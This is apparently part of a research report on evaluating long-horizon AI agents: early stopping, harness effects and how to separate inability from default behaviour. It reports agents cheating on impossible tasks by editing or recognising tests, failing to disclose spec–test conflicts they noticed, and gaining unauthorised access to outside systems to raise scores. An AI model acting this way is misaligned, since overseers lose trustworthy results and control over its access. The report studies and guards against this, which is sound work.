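In one of the experiments, letting agents submit several times and see which tests had failed raised their average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised the cheating rate on impossible versions of the tasks from 33% to 38%. This is probably the best available evidence on persistence, though the experiment changed the harness rather than the agents' instructions.

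Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested whether pressure in the prompt makes models cheat. Five models attempted 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Some prompts mentioned repeated failure and others threatened a shutdown. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while the two Claude models never did. The effect of pressure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. That doesn't rule out a modest effect, particularly for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate had little room to rise. A prompt about failure or shutdown also differs from an order to keep working.

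*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games, with prompts ranging from a simple request to win to a warning that the agent's existence depended on winning. It describes such prompts as less effective than expected.

Failing repeatedly may affect an agent more than reading about failure. *Breaking Bad* (2026) links cheating to internal activity that reflects how badly a task is going, and suggests that cheating becomes more likely as failures accumulate over a long run. In a Qwen model, this activity fell after the model cheated but stayed high in runs that kept failing. If this holds more widely, tests with short tasks would underestimate the risk of running an agent for hours.

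Agents may also exceed the scope of the task, for example by using accounts or systems nobody authorised them to use. Ozer and Nti describe several real incidents in 2026 in which agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems, at least once while looking for ways to improve an evaluation score. These incidents don't establish that an instruction to persist was the cause, but they are a good reason to enforce access limits in the harness and not only in the prompt.

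Some of the gain from a persistence method may therefore come from cheating. Adding some impossible tasks to the evaluation helps detect this. If a work-harder loop raises the pass rate by 6 points on ordinary tasks and by 5 points on impossible ones, the evaluator should read the new passes before crediting them to persistence. Preventing the agent from editing the tests also helps, though the agent can still write code that recognises the tests. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating in *ImpossibleBench* but also lowered honest performance.

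### Asking for persistence while allowing an honest failure

Clear instructions about conflicts can greatly reduce cheating. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, none of seven models cheated in 280 runs. The original prompt told agents to follow the specification but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, so some of the earlier cheating may have been a response to conflicting orders. The agents' failure to disclose the conflict is harder to excuse, because the three models that cheated recognised it in their reasoning in 95% of runs but clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

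In *ImpossibleBench*, a prompt that told agents to stop and explain any flawed test reduced GPT-5's cheating on short tasks to 1%, compared with 92% for the loosest prompt. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, a similar prompt lowered it only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents end the run by submitting a message that flagged the task for a human worked much better there, cutting GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Zhong and colleagues report a relatively small loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

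A prompt can combine these elements with a request for persistence:

> Keep working until all the finish conditions pass. If one approach fails, try a different one. If the written specification and the tests conflict, follow the specification and report the conflict. Do not change the tests, write code that recognises them, or use any account or system outside this task. Stop if something the task requires is missing and you have no permitted way to get it, if the requirements contradict each other, or if three substantially different approaches have failed and you have no evidence that another would work. Before stopping, finish any parts that are still possible. Then write a report that begins "NOT COMPLETED" and lists what works, what you tried, what blocked you and what somebody would need to provide. An accurate report is an acceptable result.

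The limit of three approaches is arbitrary, and thirty may be reasonable for a research problem. The agent must finish the remaining parts because one blocked item shouldn't end a job with 80 others. The harness can also check the agent's report. If the agent says a file is missing but the file is there, the harness can return the path and let the agent continue.

The evaluator should test the prompt on both possible and impossible tasks, since an agent may use the permission to stop as an excuse to give up. The evaluator should count how many possible tasks the agent abandons and how many impossible ones it reports honestly. Honest reports also need their own category in the results. If they count only as failures, an agent that admits it couldn't finish will score no better than one that falsely claims it did.

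## Deciding whether the shortfall is a limit of ability or a default behaviour

When a new instruction or harness raises an agent's score without cheating, the evaluator has to decide what the lower score meant. The agent may have been able to do the work but stopped early by default, or it may have lacked something that the harness supplied. The distinction matters most when a low score is meant to reassure people. A report that a model can't do a week-long job is wrong if a user can get the model to do it by adding one sentence to the prompt.

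### Two defensible positions

One position is that if a general instruction or harness change removes a shortfall, the shortfall was never a lack of ability. Such a change doesn't alter the model, and an instruction such as "keep working until every page is published" doesn't explain how to publish a page, so the model must already have had the skill to publish the remaining pages. Anyone can easily add the same instruction, so a score measured without it understates what people will get from the model. Context anxiety is a good example, since Sonnet 4.5 worked normally once its context window merely appeared larger.

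The opposing position is that judging progress, managing a budget and knowing when to continue are themselves abilities, and that a harness supplying them adds to the model. Few employers would consider an accountant who needs a supervisor to list what is missing and send her back to her desk every afternoon as able as one who finishes the annual accounts alone. Models also differ in these abilities, and training can improve them, as it did for the small model in *BAGEN* that learned to predict which puzzles were feasible. An agent that continues because it was ordered never to stop hasn't shown good judgement, since it could follow the same order on an impossible task. If anything a model can do with a harness counts as its own ability, then almost any model would look able with a harness that cuts a job into tiny steps and retries each until it passes.

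Each position is right for a different question. Someone who wants to know whether anybody could get the model to do a job should count the performance that a general change recovers. But if the plan is to run the agent unattended overnight, the user needs the score of the exact system they will run. If that system includes a harness that checks the work, part of the score is due to the harness.

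It is harder to distinguish elicitation from help with the task. A useful test is whether somebody could have written the change before seeing the task. A fixed "continue" message and a counter of remaining tool calls both pass. A step-by-step plan fails, and so does a list of the requirements that a hidden grader found unmet, because the list gives the agent information it was supposed to find itself. Such help can still be useful for diagnosis, but the score then measures performance on an easier task.

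### What each cause predicts

Several causes can produce the same early stop, but they predict different results when the evaluator changes one thing.

| Suspected cause | Change only this | Result if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of handing back | Reply "continue" and nothing else | The agent finishes without any new information |
| Wrong belief about resources or feasibility | Tell it the true remaining budget, or that a solution exists | The agent had stated a wrong estimate, and continues once it has the right one |
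| Cluttered context | Give the same files and instructions to a fresh agent | The fresh agent makes progress where the old one, told to continue, does not |
| Unclear goal | State the finish conditions | The agent works on the conditions it had left unmet, then stops |
| Real inability | Try all of the above, then a larger budget and a full plan | The agent works for longer but fails at the same point |

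A positive result is more informative than a negative one. If the agent finishes after the word "continue", it was able to do the rest. If it stops again, the cause could be any of the other four. Even a positive result doesn't fully separate the causes, because "continue" also hints that something is unfinished.

Several causes can also affect the same run. An agent writing a long document might stop after page 11, reach page 50 when told to continue, get to page 70 after a fresh start, and then come to a table it can't build. An evaluator who tried each change separately and discarded it would never see the agent reach page 70. Keeping each change that works and testing the next one on top of it avoids this problem.

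### The same 50 tasks in two harnesses

GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher in Codex than in the main SkillHorizon harness on 50 finance tasks, ten from each of the five workload bands. Liu and colleagues kept the tool-call allowances and the medium reasoning setting the same in both.

| Harness | Succeeded | Failed final answer | Reached the tool-call limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main SkillHorizon harness | 9 | 38 | 3 |
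| Codex | 42 | 8 | 0 |

At least 33 tasks went from failure to success, so the main harness's 18% score was far below what the model could do on these tasks. Codex had no command line, web access or helper agents in this test, and its tool calls went to the same simulated business with the same acceptance checks, so the model didn't succeed by going outside the task.

The cause of the gain is much less clear. In the main harness, the model had to write every reply as a single data object in a prescribed format and work through an interface built around skill files, whereas in Codex it called the business operations directly. The compaction method and the route to the model provider also changed, and the standing instructions probably differed too. Any of these changes could have kept the agent working longer or made it easier to do the work correctly.

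GPT-5.6 Sol's other results suggest that giving up early wasn't the main problem in these finance tasks. Across all 150 tasks in the main harness, it succeeded on only 26 but completed an average of 90% of the smaller goals. With an average that high, at most 19 runs can have completed less than a quarter of the goals, so most of its 124 failures must have been runs that did a fair amount of the work but left some of it undone or wrong.

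The tasks make such errors easy to miss. The agent has to choose the right format rules and the right table of customer identities for each set of records, and a script then calculates the totals. If the agent chooses the wrong table, the script can still return a plausible total. The final grader rejects the result, but the agent may have no reason to suspect an error. Telling the agent to keep working wouldn't help much unless it led the agent to recheck its choices.

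The run that stopped after 11 of 81 pages was on a document task, and Liu and colleagues report no Codex runs for those tasks. The harness comparison therefore doesn't cover the kind of task where GPT-5.6 Sol's early stopping is easiest to see.

It also doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is the best of the five models at finance. In the main harness, the other four succeeded on 33% to 39% of the 150 finance tasks, about twice its rate. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 84% in Codex, but the others might have improved there too.

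Each of the three changes can be made or left out, which gives eight possible harnesses, and Liu and colleagues tested two. Testing the other six on the same tasks, with one run per task, would take 300 more runs and would show which changes mattered and whether some only work together. If direct tool calls alone brought the score close to 84%, the old interface was the main obstacle. If the new compaction method alone did so, the main obstacle was how the old harness handled context.

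### What happened when agents knew the route

Vasudevan and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment with BABA-Bench. They added its verified routes to the opening prompt and kept the simulated world, tools, action limit and grader the same. Each route lists the operations to carry out, the evidence each operation needs and the necessary waits. Two models attempted each case three times.

| | Gemini 3.7 Flash, default | Gemini 3.7 Flash, with route | Muse Spark 1.2, default | Muse Spark 1.2, with route |
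|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached all required outcomes | 38.3% | 97.2% | 52.5% | 97.9% |
| Also broke no rule | 29.8% | 91.5% | 44.0% | 97.2% |

One case, in which a woman needs a new walker, shows how much a route supplies. The route has 27 operations. The agent has to ask the woman about her prescriber, use that clue to find a hospital's telephone operator in a directory, and get the clinic's direct number from the operator. Later it has to obtain separate consents, wait for a prescription, and arrange delivery. By default, none of the 14 models' 42 runs reached all the required outcomes. With the routes, Muse Spark passed all 47 cases in one of its three rounds, including this one.

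The experiment shows that these two models could carry out the steps and that they don't habitually quit after a fixed number of actions. Gemini left 87 of its 141 runs incomplete without the route and 4 with it. The prompt contained no special instruction to persist, so knowing what to do next was apparently enough to keep the agent going.

Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that the main problem is finding the route. That is the most natural reading, but it leaves open whether the agents couldn't find the route or stopped looking too soon, because being given the route would help in either case. By default, Gemini used an average of 46 of its 150 actions, so it could have made many more enquiries. An evaluator could test which explanation is right by sending the agent back to search with its remaining actions and no new information.

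Models that searched for longer didn't reliably succeed more often. Opus 5 averaged 71 actions and reached all the outcomes in 82% of its runs, while Inkling averaged 127 and did so in 8%. This is only a comparison between different models, but it suggests that making a weak searcher continue may not help much.

The route also shows agents what counts as finished. By default, agents see a brief but not the grader's list of required outcomes, so some may have stopped because they thought the job was done. The brief for the walker case is quite explicit, and even mentions arranging follow-up for the patient's other needs, so an unclear goal can't explain the whole shortfall. Giving agents the list of outcomes without the route would show how much of the shortfall it does explain.

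Of the 834 incomplete runs that ended before the action limit, 330 lacked only information, documents or confirmations of status, 146 lacked only actions or forms, and 358 lacked both. The 146 are good candidates for a simple nudge because those agents had found out everything they were required to, though they may not have known that a form remained.

Two further experiments with the same models show why evaluators should test their guesses about causes. Removing delays, deadlines and misleading contacts lowered the share of runs that passed all checks by 7.8 points for Gemini and 11.3 for Muse Spark, although it might seem certain to help. Vasudevan and colleagues suggest that some of these obstacles may have given the agents useful information. Lowering the reasoning setting reduced the share by 19.1 points for Gemini and 27.0 for Muse Spark. Most of Muse Spark's drop came from breaking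 rules, since the share of its runs that reached the outcomes fell by only 8.5 points.

### Mistakes in carrying out a known plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also gives models the plan and the knowledge they need, to isolate mistakes in execution. Larger models carried out far more steps correctly than small ones, even when the two were about equally accurate on a single step.

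Small differences in accuracy compound over a long task, just as small chances of stopping do. An evaluator who tests single steps could easily miss the difference between an agent that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 99.5% right, and then blame the weaker agent's failures on long tasks on poor persistence.

Models also made more mistakes when their context already contained their own earlier ones, and the limits of long contexts didn't fully explain this. The effect was no weaker in larger models, but it was weaker in models that reason before answering. When an agent's work gets steadily worse, the earlier mistakes in its context may therefore be part of the cause. If so, a fresh agent with the same plan and a corrected set of files should do better than the old agent. If both make the same mistakes, the old errors in the context weren't the main problem.

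These results are compatible with the high scores in BABA-Bench, where the longest verified route had 45 operations. An agent can be reliable over 45 steps and still fail over a thousand. Neither experiment shows how often an agent with a complete plan would stop early on a much longer task.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, took a different approach and classified failures. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A language model then labelled the failures using seven categories:

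- the environment changed, or the agent missed a change
- the instruction was unclear, or the agent misunderstood it
- the agent made a false assumption
- the agent planned badly
- the agent overlooked a constraint that was still in its context
- early mistakes carried over into later steps
- information dropped out of the agent's context or memory

None of the categories is specifically for stopping early. If an agent stops because it wrongly treats its file as having only 49 lines, the failure would presumably fall under false assumptions, while leaving half the job out of its plan would fall under planning. Evaluators can therefore use the labels to help explain an early stop they have already found, but not to measure how common early stops are.

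Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute 72.5% of the failures to the process of carrying out the task and 27.5% to the design of the agent, such as its memory. They argue that larger models alone probably won't fix the main problems, and recommend better planning, checking and memory. They may be right, but they didn't test any of these remedies. Labelling a failed run can identify what went wrong, but finding out what would have prevented the failure requires another run with something changed. They also checked the language model's labels against a human annotator's on only 40 failed runs, though the agreement was good (a kappa of 0.84).

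One of their methods for building long tasks, joining several independent short tasks into one, would be a good test of whether length itself is the problem. Suppose an agent completes each of ten short tasks 98% of the time. If length made no difference, it would complete all ten in a single run about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). If it manages only 40%, the difficulty of the individual tasks can't explain the gap. The evaluator can then look for early stops, a cluttered context or mistakes keeping track of ten jobs.

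### A protocol for telling them apart

A fair test compares two sets of runs that differ in only one respect. The steps below cover the main ways such a comparison can go wrong.

1. **Keep everything else the same.** Both sets need the same model version, reasoning setting, tasks, grader and maximum budget. The budget should include any tokens that the new method spends on summaries or on a second agent that checks the work.

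2. **Choose tasks that somebody has shown to be achievable, and balance the types.** Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on 500 finance tasks of similar length. It solved 162 of 166 tasks of one type, 50 of 167 of another and 1 of 167 of the third. Even with the types balanced, the success rate in random samples of 50 tasks mostly ranged from 36% to 48%. A persistence method has almost no room to help with the first type, and may not be able to help with the third.

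3. **Make one change at a time.** If the change adds text to the prompt, the comparison runs should get a neutral message of similar length.

4. **Repeat the runs in both sets.** In BABA-Bench, GLM-5.2 reached all the required outcomes in 20, 27 and 30 of the 47 cases in three rounds with identical settings. An evaluator who ran the default once, changed a sentence and ran it again could have mistaken that 21-point difference for a result.

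5. **Spend the extra tokens on fresh attempts as a control.** Keeping an agent at work usually uses more tokens, and more tokens can buy better results in other ways. Kimi K3 passed all checks in 36.9% of its BABA-Bench runs, but it passed 61.7% of the cases at least once in three rounds. Simply trying again could therefore add 25 points, provided that something can pick out the successful attempt. In the control, the agent starts over with an empty folder each time it submits, until it has used as many tokens as the new method. A check that the agent could also have used then chooses which attempt counts.

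6. **Read the new successes for cheating and broken rules.** A method that keeps agents working may also give them more chances to break a rule. Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs in which the same model reached all the outcomes of the same case, once by the rules and once not. The run that broke a rule was six actions longer on average. This doesn't show that the extra length caused the violation, but a grader that looks only at the final result would miss it altogether.

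7. **Look for leaked hints.** The evaluator should list everything the new method tells the agent and where that information comes from. A harness can leak the answer without containing a word about the task. If it sends the agent back to work only when a hidden grader has rejected the submission, the word "continue" means "your answer is wrong". The harness should either intercept every submission, including correct ones, or rely on checks that the agent can see.

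If the agent now spends the whole budget on every one of the impossible tasks that help detect cheating, the harness has only overridden the agent's decisions about when to stop.

### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 100 tasks known to be achievable, with a limit of one million tokens each. By default, 30 attempts succeed, 50 stop early and 20 reach the limit. When the evaluator adds handoff at each submission, 55 succeed, 15 stop early and 30 reach the limit.

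The totals hide what happened to individual tasks, so the evaluator also compares the two results for each one.

| Result by default | Succeeds with handoff | Stops early with handoff | Reaches the limit with handoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 27 | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| Stops early | 24 | 12 | 14 | 50 |
| Reaches the limit | 4 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 55 | 15 | 30 | 100 |

Handoff led to success on 28 tasks that the agent had failed by default and to failure on 3 that it had solved by default, for a net gain of 25 tasks. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of some larger set, the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 15 to 35 percentage points. Repeated runs would show whether handoff or chance caused the 3 failures.

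The 25 points are a lower bound on what elicitation can recover on these tasks, because handoff is only one method and the best method would do at least as well. A clearer statement of the goal might help some of the 15 runs that still stopped early succeed. Keeping the old agent's result whenever it was already correct would recover the 3 lost tasks, if a check visible to the agent can identify them. The two sets of runs together solved 58 different tasks, so the model has already been seen to solve more than 55.

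This holds only if the new successes are genuine. If the evaluator finds that the agent rewrote the tests in 2 of the 28, the gain falls to 23. If the handoff summaries contained results from the hidden grader, the evaluator has to fix the leak and run the tasks again.

The control with fresh attempts separates the gain from trying again from the gain from building on earlier work. Suppose the default runs used 400,000 tokens on average and the handoff runs used 900,000. The evaluator then uses 900,000 tokens per task on attempts that each start from scratch, and 42 tasks succeed. The agent would have gained 12 points just by trying again, and building on earlier work would account for the other 13. All 25 points count as elicitation, since the model did the work in either case, but only the 13 support the claim that in the default runs the agent abandoned work it could have continued.

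The other 45 failures don't prove inability. In 15 runs, the agent stopped too early to show whether it could do the rest. In the 30 runs that reached the limit, the agent may have needed more budget or wasted what it had. These 30 include 14 tasks on which the agent had stopped early by default. If completion on those tasks rose from 10% to 70%, the obvious next test is a larger budget. If it stayed at 10%, a larger budget is unlikely to help, and the evaluator should try giving the agent a plan.

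Giving the agent a plan can narrow down the explanation, but it changes the task. If the agent then succeeds, the evaluator knows that it can carry out the steps, but not whether it could have found them itself. If it fails at the same step in several attempts with a plan, a clean context and budget to spare, inability becomes the most likely explanation. Even then, the evaluator should check that the tools work, because an agent that can't open a certain type of file will fail every time, and a better file viewer might fix that.

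So a success can show that a model is able to do a task, but a claim of inability always depends on what the evaluator tried. The results so far show that the agent completes about 30% of these tasks if left alone, and that the same model completes at least 55% with handoff. They don't support the claim that it can't do the rest.

### What to disclose

Readers need enough information to judge how hard the evaluator tried. A report should give the exact model version, reasoning setting and harness, and print the standing instructions in full. It should state the budget, what counted towards it and whether the agent could see it. For each set of runs, it should give the number of repeats, the tokens used and how the runs ended. It should also give the number of successes the evaluator rejected for cheating, and list anything the agent could have learned only from the harness.

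The report should include the methods that didn't work. An evaluator who tries ten methods on the same 100 tasks and reports the best will tend to overstate that method's benefit, because its score is probably partly due to luck. Choosing the method on one set of tasks and measuring it on another avoids this.

The wording of the result should separate what the agent did by default from what the evaluator got it to do. For the example above, it could read:

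With a limit of one million tokens per task, the agent completed 30 of 100 tasks on its own and 55 with handoff. Of the 45 handoff runs that did not complete the task, 15 ended early and 30 reached the limit. We did not test whether the agent would complete those tasks with another method or a larger budget.

Evaluators who compare models should also report how much work they put into eliciting each model's best performance. If they spent two weeks adjusting the harness to one model and then ran four others in it unchanged, the ranking partly reflects those two weeks. They should make the same number of attempts to find a better harness for each model, and report each model's default score beside its best.
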